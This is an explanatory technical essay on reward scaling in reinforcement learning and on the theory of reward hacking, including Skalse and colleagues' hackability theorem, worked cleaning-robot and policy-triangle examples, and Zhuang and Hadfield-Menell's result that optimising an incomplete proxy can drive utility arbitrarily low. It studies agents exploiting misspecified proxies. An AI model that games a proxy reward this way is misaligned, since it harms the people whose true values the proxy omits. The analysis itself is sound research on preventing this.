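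Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, but it can still ruin learning. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested this on Catch, a small game where the player catches a falling ball with a paddle. Luo used A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy together with a prediction of its return and favours actions that turn out better than predicted. Luo multiplied the rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and trained A2C with and without Pop-Art, using 12 runs of 2,000 learning rounds for each combination. Luo then divided the returns by the multiplier before scoring them, so a score of 0 always means random play and 1 means perfect play. Each reported score is the average of the middle half of the runs.

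| Reward multiplier | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

With rewards multiplied by 1,000, plain A2C learned essentially nothing, although the ranking of policies was the same as with unmultiplied rewards. Pop-Art fixed this completely but did not help when rewards were very small.

Luo used standard A2C settings with one fixed learning rate, so the test shows that A2C is sensitive to reward scale but doesn't rule out that it could learn from large rewards. Hessel and colleagues (2019) saw a similar failure in a chain of nine states when they made the rewards much larger or smaller. They point out that choosing a new learning rate for each scale would solve a problem this small, but not larger ones. The damage also varies by game. In a simplified Breakout, Luo's A2C kept about 92% of its usual reward rate when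 rewards were multiplied by 100 and 77% when they were multiplied by 0.01. In a simplified Freeway, it kept about 70% with the larger rewards and less than 1% with the smaller ones.

### What has replaced capping

The large Atari agents that came after DQN mostly stopped capping rewards and compressed the predicted returns instead. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, introduced the method, which passes each target return z through the function

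h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz,

where ε is a small positive number. Ignoring the εz term, a return of 25 becomes 4.1 and a return of 1,600 becomes 39. The larger return still counts for more, but about 10 times as much instead of 64. Their agent beat the average human in 40 of 42 games, though it also learned from human demonstrations and used a discount factor of 0.999. This compression became the dominant way to handle uncapped Atari rewards, and Agent57 uses it, as Dann and Thangarajah report in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

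The network learns the average of the compressed returns. For positive returns, h therefore makes gambles less attractive, much as the square root did with sums of money, and this can reverse a ranking. Pop-Art avoids this problem because it only shifts and rescales returns.

Disco103, a recent learning rule that researchers found by automated search, uses the same kind of compression. It set a record on the Atari benchmark. In Luo's tests on Catch, it scored at least 0.83 at every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. Compression alone does not explain this, because the rule failed at multipliers of 0.1 and below when Luo reset its internal memory after every update.

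Schaul and colleagues tried keeping both rewards. Their network had ten outputs, five trained on capped rewards and five on raw ones, each with a different discount factor. A selection rule chose the output most likely to earn a high real score, so the agent could follow the capped reward in games where that worked and ignore it elsewhere. This design did little better than a single output at first, but much better once they rescaled the errors so that no output dominated training, although they ran each game only once.

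Capping is still the default in several popular software libraries for Atari research, as Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) describes agents trained on capped rewards, with results reported as raw scores, as with DQN. Outside Atari, some researchers cap only part of the reward. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026), the task is to hold a mechanical system steady, and the reward includes a penalty for speed. Rare bursts of high speed produced huge penalties that distorted the network's predictions. Capping only the penalty restored much of the lost performance.

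## A cleaning robot: leaving rooms out and rounding values

Capping the rewards in a video game discards information about how much each one is worth. People also simplify rewards by leaving out some of the things that matter. Skalse and colleagues illustrate both simplifications with a household robot that has few enough policies for us to check every pair.

The house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the robot decides once which rooms to clean. Each room has a reward of zero or more, listed in the order [attic, bedroom, kitchen], and a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. With rewards [1, 2, 3], for example, cleaning the attic and the kitchen has a value of 4. There are eight deterministic policies, one for each set of rooms, which gives 28 pairs to compare.

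### Leaving rooms out

Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out the kitchen, and [1, 0, 0] leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom.

| Rooms cleaned | True [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
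| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with respect to the true reward because a policy with a higher proxy value never has a lower true value. Policies with a proxy value of 0 have a true value of at most 1, those with a proxy value of 1 have a true value of 1 or 2, and those with a proxy value of 2 have a true value of at least 2.

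The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it reverses the order of a single pair of policies. It values cleaning only the attic at 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen at 0, while their true values are 1 and 2.

Although [1, 1, 0] is unhackable, it isn't a formal simplification of [1, 1, 1], because it breaks a tie. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen are equally good under the true reward but not under the proxy. Leaving out the kitchen would be a simplification if the true reward were [4, 2, 1]. The eight policies would then have true values from 0 to 7, and the proxy [4, 2, 0] would only merge them in neighbouring pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on). Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, which flattens into a square when the proxy ignores a room. Because the whole cube flattens at once, an owner who doesn't care about the attic as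 long as the other two rooms are clean can only express this by setting the attic's reward to 0, which also makes the attic irrelevant when the other rooms are dirty.

For a house with any number of rooms, a designer can test whether a proxy is hackable by looking for two sets of rooms that the proxy and the true reward rank in strictly opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues found no obvious way to turn this test into simple rules for what a designer can safely omit. Their intuition is that omissions are fine if everything omitted, taken together, matters less than any one thing that remains.

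That intuition works when the remaining rooms are worth the same, but it can fail when they are not. With a true reward of [3, 2, 1.5], the kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. Yet the proxy [3, 2, 0] ranks cleaning the attic alone (3) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (2), while their true values are 3 and 3.5. If a proxy keeps the true values of the remaining rooms, it is unhackable exactly when the omitted rooms together are worth no more than the smallest gap between any two different totals that the remaining rooms can produce. Here those totals are 0, 2, 3 and 5, so the smallest gap is 1, and the proxy is hackable because the kitchen is worth 1.5.

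### Rounding values

A designer can also keep every room but give them all the same value. The proxy is then [1, 1, 1], which just counts clean rooms.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy [1, 1, 1] | True [1, 1.5, 2] | True [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
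| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With the true reward [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy is unhackable because every set of two rooms is worth more than any single room. With [1, 1.5, 3], it is hackable, again because of one pair of policies. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning only the kitchen (1), but their true values are 2.5 and 3.

For three rooms the exact rule is easy to derive. Call the true values a ≤ b ≤ c. Because the proxy counts rooms, a reversal needs a smaller set of rooms that is worth more than a larger one. Cleaning nothing is never worth more than cleaning something, and no set is worth more than all three rooms, so only a comparison of one room with two can cause trouble. The worst case sets the most valuable room against the two least valuable. There is therefore no reversal as long as

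a + b ≥ c.

In the first example, 1 + 1.5 is more than 2, and in the second it is less than 3. If the sum equals the third value, as with [1, 1.5, 2.5], the proxy breaks a tie but doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies.

Rounding becomes riskier as the number of rooms grows, because small differences add up. With five rooms, rounding is safe only if the two most valuable rooms together are worth no more than the three least valuable. With 101 rooms, the same applies to the top 50 and the bottom 51. If the values rise in equal steps from 1, the most valuable room can be worth up to 3 in a three-room house, 2 in a five-room house and only 1.04 in a 101-room house.

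Even when counting rooms fails, a better proxy exists. Skalse and colleagues set out to prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, some proxy is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A robot with a single room violates this condition because it has only two policies, so any proxy that doesn't rank them equal either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

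The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and uses the fact that two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking. Lowering the kitchen's value in [1, 1.5, 3] produces the first tie at 2.5, where the kitchen is worth as much as the attic and bedroom together. So [1, 1.5, 2.5] is an unhackable proxy for [1, 1.5, 3], but this method fails if the robot may also choose rooms at random.

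### Omitted attributes in a world of trade-offs

In all these examples, cleaning every room is among the best policies under both the proxy and the true reward. The reversals lower the true reward when the robot can't clean every room. If its battery lasts long enough for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, a robot rewarded for the number of rooms it cleans will skip the kitchen, and an owner with the true reward [1, 1.5, 3] gets 2.5 instead of 3.

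Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world where such trade-offs are unavoidable. They describe it with L numerical attributes, each with a lowest possible value, or floor. A person's utility depends on all L attributes and rises with each one. The proxy also rises with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one. Because resources are limited, a constraint function C, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below 0. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

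If the world settles down under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because it uses resources without adding to the proxy. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the robot could not yet have reached the proxy's maximum.

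The paper gives the example of a system that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and community well-being is extremely hard.

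Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7 (made-up values), so utility starts at 16. If the system shifts resources evenly toward revenue and engagement, utility rises to its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1 as revenue and engagement rise to 7.07 and the other two fall to 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in their own run, and utility ends below its starting level for every pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

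### How low utility can go

The loss in this example is limited because pushing diversity below zero would increase its square, which would use up resources instead of freeing them. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concerns much larger losses, which require an omitted attribute that can keep falling and keep freeing resources. For any level of utility, however low, maximising the proxy ends with utility at or below that level if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough.

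This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute exactly when, for each utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Compactness guarantees that the proxy reaches a highest value somewhere in this set. From there, the robot can raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute and raising an included one, if the omitted attribute is still above its floor. The proxy's maximum must therefore lie outside the set, where utility is below u.

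Suppose a house has two rooms, an attic and a kitchen, whose cleanliness scores can add up to at most 10. A score can go below zero if the robot strips a room for supplies. A room with score x gives the owner a utility of 1 − e^(−x), so each further point is worth less than the one before. Both scores start at 5, for a total utility of about 1.99. The proxy includes only the attic.

| Lowest possible kitchen score | Final attic score | Final utility |
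|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| −3 | 13 | −18.1 |
| −10 | 20 | −22,024 |

If utility were the sum of the two scores, the owner would lose nothing, because each point lost in the kitchen would be gained in the attic and the sum would stay at 10. The owner loses utility because of diminishing returns, which make extra points in the attic almost worthless while each further point lost in the kitchen does more harm. Increasing resource use can have a similar effect, as in the recommendation example, where each further unit of revenue uses more of the limited resources than the last.

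A reversal is a much weaker finding. The proxy [1, 0, 0] misranks one pair of policies whose true values differ by 1, and every policy in that house has a true value from 0 to 3. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that we can know two rewards are hackable without knowing whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. It calls a policy beneficial if the outcome is better than it would have been without the agent, and harmful if it is worse. By that standard, a robot that cleans only the attic is beneficial, since the owner gets 1 instead of 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also compare utility with its level before any optimisation, and in their model the person eventually ends up worse off than with no robot.

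Skalse and colleagues note that this stronger conclusion depends on conditions such as diminishing returns, whereas hackable rewards occur in MDPs of every kind. The conclusion also describes where the robot ends up after optimizing the proxy as far as possible. The recommendation system would have raised utility from 16 to 20 if it had stopped halfway.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

The theorem covers proxies that leave out attributes, but not proxies that round their values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) reports Neth's objection that a proxy may respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. Counting clean rooms is one such proxy.

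Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can also be disastrous when it is wrong about a single outcome. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People rate sending both trains straight on at 0.9, turning one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. An agent that uses the same ratings except for rating the crash at 1 will cause a crash if it optimises well enough.

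They prove that this can happen whenever there are finitely many outcomes, people do not rate them all the same and no outcome is rated perfect. If a test of the agent's values allows even one wrong rating, some proxy that passes will lead to the worst outcome. Each extra switch doubles the number of outcomes, so the share of wrong ratings that a safe test could allow shrinks quickly. This result only shows that some bad proxy would pass, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to every proxy with an omission. The cleaning robot's proxy cannot fail in quite this way, because three non-negative room rewards determine the values of all eight policies, so cleaning every room is always best or tied for best.

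### Protecting what the proxy omits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say it is unclear whether designers could easily avoid scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies.

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes. The proxy can then be the person's own utility function with those attributes fixed at their starting values, and every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Shrinking the policy set in this way removes the reversal that makes the proxy hackable. If the cleaning robot may only choose whether to clean the attic, [1, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 1] rank its two remaining policies the same way. This is difficult because the designer has to protect many attributes without knowing what they all are.

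The other remedy is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals with one built on the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility then rises, as long as those attributes yield strictly more than the rest, the robot moves slowly enough between updates, and it never wastes resources. If it might waste them, the only way to guarantee that utility won't fall is to switch the robot off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state when utility is concave and the constraint is convex, but the robot then has to meet the conditions of both remedies.

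## Three actions chosen by chance: why different rewards must disagree

Among the cleaning robot's eight deterministic policies, the proxy [1, 1, 0] never reverses a ranking given by the true reward [1, 1, 1]. Reversals become possible if the robot may choose its rooms at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic with probability 0.6 and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy ranks the attic policy higher, 0.6 to 0, but the true reward ranks the kitchen policy higher, 1 to 0.6.

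The reversal happens because cleaning the attic and cleaning the kitchen are equally good under the true reward, while the attic is one point better under the proxy. If cleaning the attic becomes slightly less certain, the kitchen becomes the better choice under the true reward, but the attic's lead under the proxy shrinks only a little. The reversal therefore occurs at any probability strictly between 0 and 1, not just at 0.6.

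Proxies that round values fail in a similar way. Counting rooms is unhackable with respect to [1, 1.5, 2] on the deterministic policies. But cleaning only the kitchen with probability 0.8 has a true value of 1.6 and a proxy value of 0.8, while always cleaning only the attic is worth 1 under both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

### A triangle of policies

A case with one state and three actions shows why no cleverer proxy would avoid the problem. The agent chooses once from the actions low, middle and high. The first reward function assigns them rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the second assigns them 0, 0 and 1.

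| Policy | First reward (0, 1, 2) | Second reward (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 0 | 0 |
| Always middle | 1 | 0 |
| Always high | 2 | 1 |
| Low with probability 0.6, high with 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

On the three deterministic policies, the second reward is a simplification of the first. Adding the mixed policy creates a reversal, because that policy is worse than the middle action under the first reward but better under the second.

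Each policy can be drawn as a point in a triangle with one action at each corner. The closer the point is to a corner, the more probability the policy gives to that action. Value is linear in these probabilities, so policies of equal value lie on a straight line, and all the lines for one reward are parallel. Under the second reward, low and middle are both worth 0, so its lines run parallel to the side joining those two corners. Under the first reward, the middle action and an even mix of low and high are both worth 1, so its lines run parallel to the line from the middle corner to the midpoint of the opposite side.

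One line of each kind passes through the middle corner, and the two lines enclose a wedge. Every policy strictly inside the wedge is worth less than 1 under the first reward and more than 0 under the second, so it forms a reversal with the middle action. These are the policies that sometimes choose high, but less often than low, and they fill half of the triangle.

The lines cross at the same angle everywhere, so reversals also occur away from the corners. For example, take a policy that chooses each action a third of the time. If the probability of middle rises by 0.03, while low falls by 0.02 and high by 0.01, the policy's value rises by 0.01 under the first reward and falls by 0.01 under the second. The same shift has the same effect on any policy that gives low a probability of at least 0.02 and high at least 0.01. If either probability is smaller but both are above zero, a smaller shift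 in the same proportions also produces a reversal.

Two rewards can avoid this only if their lines are parallel or one of them has no lines. The lines of (1, 3, 5) are parallel to those of (0, 1, 2), because middle is again halfway between low and high, and the two rewards are equivalent. The lines of (5, 3, 1) are also parallel to these, but its values increase in the opposite direction, so it reverses every strict preference. A trivial reward such as (4, 4, 4) has no lines, because every policy in the triangle has the same value.

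Two reward functions can be nearly identical and still rank policies differently. The rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1.01, 2) differ only in the middle action, which is worth 1 under the first and 1.01 under the second. A policy that chooses high with probability 0.5025 and low otherwise is worth 1.005 under both, so it ranks above always choosing the middle action under the first reward and below it under the second.

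### The theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds in every finite MDP. They show in Theorem 1 that, on any policy set containing an *open* set, two reward functions are equivalent if they are unhackable and neither is trivial.

A set of policies is open if every policy in it stays in it after any small enough change to its action probabilities. In the triangle, the inside of a small circle is open, but a side is not, because a small change can move a policy off it. The set of all randomised policies contains an open set, namely the policies that give every action a positive probability in every state. The only assumption the theorem needs about the transition probabilities is the standing one that every state is reachable.

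The paper's abstract gives a shorter version, in which two rewards can be unhackable over all randomised policies only if one of them is constant. This leaves out equivalent rewards, such as (0, 1, 2) and its double. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the result as requiring the proxy to be a rescaled copy of the true reward. That leaves out trivial proxies and equivalent ones such as (1, 2, 3), which adds 1 to every entry of (0, 1, 2).

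The result depends on values being linear in visit counts. In an online summary of the paper *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse contrasts rewards with two functions common in neural networks: ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that always rises. ReLU and tanh never rank two numbers in strictly opposite orders, but they are not equivalent, because ReLU ties all the negative numbers and tanh does not. Unhackable simplifications would be easy to find if policies were isolated points and a reward could give each one any value, but randomised policies fill in the space between the points, and linearity fixes their values.

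### A short proof for policies with memory

The proof is easiest if policies may depend on the past. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Among the policies that are best under the first reward, one with the highest value under the second is best under both. Any policy with a higher value under the second would have a lower value under the first, and unhackability rules out such a reversal. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both.

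Now let the agent toss a weighted coin once at the start, then follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the value of this coin-toss policy under each reward rises linearly from its minimum to its maximum. Any policy π therefore has the same value as the coin-toss policy at exactly one λ under each reward. Call it α for the first reward and β for the second. If α and β differ, the coin-toss policy with λ halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other. If the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, α must equal β for every policy, so both rewards rank policies by the same number.

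In the triangle, high is the best action under both rewards and low is the worst. The middle action has α = 0.5 and β = 0. At λ = 0.25, halfway between α and β, the coin-toss policy is worth 0.5 under the first reward, where the middle action is worth 1. Under the second reward, the coin-toss policy is worth 0.25 and the middle action is worth 0. The middle action is therefore better under the first reward and worse under the second.

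A policy that depends only on the current state cannot use the result of an earlier coin toss, and tossing a new coin at every step gives different visit counts, as it did for the factory manager. If the policy set includes all such policies, one of them still has the same visit counts as the mixture. Its action probabilities are found by averaging the visit counts of the two original policies, then dividing the count for each action by the total for its state. With the factory machine, an even mix of run-only and run-and-repair runs a worn machine ½ times and repairs it ⅓ times. A policy that runs a worn machine with probability 0.6 at every visit has the same visit counts, and so the same item value of 4.5. But if the policy set is only a small part of all policies, it may not include these matching policies.

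### The general proof

Skalse and colleagues' proof covers small sets too. It has three steps.

1. **Open sets of policies give open sets of visit counts.** In an open set, every policy takes every action with positive probability, since otherwise a small change could push a probability below zero. Each policy therefore visits every state, and dividing its visit counts recovers its action probabilities. It follows that no two policies in the set share the same visit counts. Visit counts also have as many free dimensions as policies, namely the number of states times one less than the number of actions. For both the triangle and the factory machine, this is 2. By a theorem of topology called invariance of domain, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets. So there is a small ball of visit counts, all of which belong to policies in the set.

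2. **Crossing surfaces create a reversal.** Visit counts with equal value form a flat surface, which is a line when there are two dimensions. Suppose the surfaces for the two rewards cross at a point inside the ball. The wedge between them then contains visit counts that are better than that point under one reward and worse under the other. Some of these lie in the ball, so actual policies have them, and the rewards are hackable. For unhackable rewards, the surfaces must coincide.

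3. **Linearity extends the result to the whole policy set.** Take any two policies that tie under the first reward, however far they are from the ball. Shrink the difference between their visit counts until it fits inside the ball. The shrunken difference still has a value of 0 under the first reward, so it lies along the shared surface, and its value under the second reward is 0 too. Scaling it back up shows that the two policies also tie under the second reward.

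Swapping the two rewards in the last step shows that they have exactly the same ties. Since no strict preference is reversed either, the two rankings are identical.

### Restricting the policies

Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies close to the best proxy value, or only policies that mostly take one action in each state, does not prevent different rewards from disagreeing. A designer might choose the first restriction because a good learning algorithm should not end up with a terrible policy, and the second because many algorithms settle on one action per state and deviate only occasionally, to explore. However, the policies within ε of the best value contain an open set for every ε above 0, and so do the policies that choose some action with probability at least δ in every state, for every δ below 1.

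The triangle gives an example of both. Let (0, 0, 1) be the proxy reward and (0, 1, 2) the true reward. A policy that chooses high with probability 0.9 and middle otherwise has a proxy value of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. A policy that chooses high with probability 0.92 and low otherwise has a higher proxy value, 0.92, but a lower true value, 1.84. Both policies are within 0.1 of the best proxy value, and both choose one action at least 90% of the time.

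The restriction does reduce the damage. As long as high keeps a probability of at least 0.9, no change that raises the proxy can lower the true reward by as much as 0.1. The theorem guarantees a reversal in every open set, but a small set may contain only small reversals. The same applies to another restriction that *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* mentions, keeping the policy close to a given base policy.

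For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, the answer varies. In the triangle, take the set made up of the high corner and the whole side joining low and middle. Under (0, 1, 2), policies on that side have values from 0 to 1, and the high corner has value 2. Under (0, 0, 1), every policy on the side has value 0, and the high corner has value 1. The second reward gives equal value to infinitely many policies that the first ranks differently, but it reverses no rankings, so it is a non-trivial simplification.

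Adding the other two sides of the triangle rules out any nontrivial simplification. A simplification has to keep the tie between the middle action and the even mix of low and high, so it must put the middle action's reward exactly halfway between the other two. Any reward that does so is equivalent to the original, fully reversed or trivial, and only the trivial one is a simplification. This second policy set, consisting of all three sides, comes from the workshop version by Skalse and colleagues. The text of the later paper prints the formula for the first set twice.

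Finite sets of policies contain no open set either, so the theorem does not rule out unhackable proxies such as those for the cleaning robot's deterministic policies.

### Wrong models of the environment

A program with a perfect reward function can still go wrong if it plans with a faulty *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of each action. In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extended the theorem to this case. It defines two transition models as exploitable if, with the same reward function, they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders.

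For example, suppose the factory machine earns 3 when it is run in good condition, 1.1 when it is run worn, and nothing while it is being repaired. In reality, run-only is worth 4.1 and run-and-repair is worth 4. A faulty model gives a good machine a 50% chance of staying good after a run. In that model, run-only is worth about 4.73 and run-and-repair is worth 4.8, so a planner using the model picks the wrong policy.

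Skalse and colleagues' proof does not apply to two transition models. It relies on each policy having a single list of visit counts, which puts the flat surfaces for both reward functions in the same space. Under two transition models, each policy has two lists of visit counts, so there is no common space in which the surfaces could cross.

The 2026 proof works with the action probabilities. At each policy, the *gradient* of the value is the direction of change in those probabilities that raises the value fastest. If the gradients of two value functions point in different directions, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. The two value functions then rank the policies before and after the step in opposite orders, which is a reversal. Avoiding reversals therefore requires the two gradients to point the same way wherever neither is zero.

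The two rankings are then identical. Each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so gradients that are parallel throughout one small region are parallel everywhere. Among policies that take every action with positive probability, those with the same first value form a connected set. Because the gradients are parallel, the second value is also constant on this set. The second value therefore depends only on the first and rises with it.

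The argument applies whether the two value functions differ because of the reward or because of the transition model. One special case is Skalse and colleagues' theorem about rewards. Another is that any two transition models that are neither equivalent nor trivial are exploitable on every policy set containing an open set. As with rewards, this holds even among near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies. Researchers usually judge world models by how accurately they predict or how well the resulting policies perform, but even an accurate model can reverse a ranking of policies.

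The paper also shows that a faulty reward can reproduce any reversal caused by a faulty model. This reward function equals the true visit counts of the policy that ranks higher under the model minus those of the policy that is actually better. In the machine example, the reward is ⅓ for running a good machine, −1 for running a worn one and ⅔ for repairing a worn one. Under this reward, run-and-repair has a value of about 0.89 in the real environment, and run-only has a value of about −0.67.

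### Is the definition too strict?

Any reversal counts, however small or unlikely to come up in training, so (0, 1, 2) is hackable with (0, 1.01, 2) just as it is with its exact opposite, (2, 1, 0). Skalse and colleagues think their definition may be too strict, mainly because it is symmetric and so also counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which is usually harmless. They note that such behaviour could do harm if it is simple, because a learner might find it early and people might then trust the proxy before further training lowers the true reward.

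They reply that working out the consequences of a strict definition is a useful first step for theory. They also avoid ruling out strange policies in advance, because training is hard to predict. In one experiment they cite, Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated robot, learned to turn cartwheels, and its score went so far beyond earlier results that it broke the simulator.

The results on near-optimal policies answer part of the objection by showing that reversals do not depend on bad or highly random policies, but they do not address the size of the reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that its own definition has the same weakness, and says that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety.

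Laidlaw and colleagues are more critical, calling the requirement "clearly too restrictive". They want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true one, and a test that almost every proxy fails cannot do this. They suggest checking instead whether the proxy correlates with the true reward on familiar behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the strict definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the corrected reward, so the corrected reward can pass.

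Skalse and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a reward function for a narrow task will practically always be hackable with respect to one that expresses everything people value. They therefore doubt that designers can use rewards to specify narrow tasks safely. They also write that rewards learned from human data are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". The second half of that claim goes further than the proof, which shows only that a reversal exists. Their practical advice doesn't depend on it. They suggest using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy itself before deploying it.

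## Two states and four policies: every ranking listed

Unhackable proxies can exist when the policy set is finite, as with the deterministic policies of a finite MDP. Skalse and colleagues study this case using an MDP so small that we can list every ranking a reward function can produce. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Each action takes the agent to the state with the same number. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor is ½.

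There are four deterministic policies. *Stay* remains in whichever state it starts in, and *switch* changes state at every step. *To-0* always chooses action 0, and *to-1* always chooses action 1. Skalse and colleagues label each policy with its action in state 0 followed by its action in state 1, so stay is π₀₁. The visit counts are:

| Policy | State 0, action 0 | State 0, action 1 | State 1, action 0 | State 1, action 1 |
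|---|---|---|---|---|
| To-0 (π₀₀) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay (π₀₁) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch (π₁₀) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To-1 (π₁₁) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

### Four points in a plane

The two middle columns count moves between the states, and they determine the outer two columns. Let x be the number of moves from 0 to 1, and y the number from 1 to 0. Each policy is then a point in a plane, and the four points are the corners of a kite: stay at (0, 0), to-0 at (0, ½), to-1 at (½, 0) and switch at (1, 1).

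Write r₀₁ for the reward for taking action 1 in state 0, and so on. Multiplying rewards by visit counts and collecting terms gives

J = r₀₀ + r₁₁ + px + qy,

where p = r₀₁ + r₁₁ − 2r₀₀ and q = r₁₀ + r₀₀ − 2r₁₁.

The sum r₀₀ + r₁₁ contributes the same amount to every policy's value, so the ranking depends only on p and q. To-0 has value q/2, to-1 has value p/2 and switch has value p + q, all relative to stay.

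We can draw p and q as an arrow in the plane of the kite. The further a policy lies in the direction of the arrow, the higher it ranks. Two policies tie exactly when the arrow is at right angles to the line joining them. The four policies form six pairs, and no two of the six connecting lines are parallel. As the arrow makes a full turn, it therefore produces 12 separate ties, two for each pair. Between one tie and the next the ranking stays the same, so there are 12 strict rankings, out of the 24 orders in which one could list four policies. Half a turn gives these six:

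| Example of (p, q) | Ranking, worst to best | Next pair to tie |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | stay, to-0, to-1, switch | to-0 and to-1 |
| (1, 2) | stay, to-1, to-0, switch | stay and to-1 |
| (−1, 3) | to-1, stay, to-0, switch | to-0 and switch |
| (−2, 3) | to-1, stay, switch, to-0 | stay and switch |
| (−3, 2) | to-1, switch, stay, to-0 | to-1 and switch |
| (−3, 1) | switch, to-1, stay, to-0 | stay and to-0 |

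The other half turn gives the same six rankings in reverse.

Each strict ranking borders two rankings with a single tie, and these are its only non-trivial simplifications. No non-trivial reward can tie three policies, because no three corners of the kite lie on one line. Nor can one tie two separate pairs, because the lines through the two pairs would have to be parallel, and the kite has no such lines. If we allow ties, there are 75 ways to rank four policies, and reward functions can produce 25 of them: the 12 strict rankings, 12 with a single tie, and the trivial one. Skalse and colleagues found the strict rankings and their simplifications by computer, and released software that does the same for other environments.

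### Changing one reward

In an example from Skalse and colleagues, actions 0 and 1 earn rewards of 0 and 3 in state 0, and 2 and 1 in state 1. If we replace the 2 with a variable r, we can compare the rankings on either side of a tie.

| r | To-0 | Stay | To-1 | Switch | Ranking, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | stay, to-0, to-1, switch |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | stay = to-0, to-1, switch |
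| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | to-0, stay, to-1, switch |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | to-0, stay, to-1 = switch |
| −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | to-0, stay, switch, to-1 |

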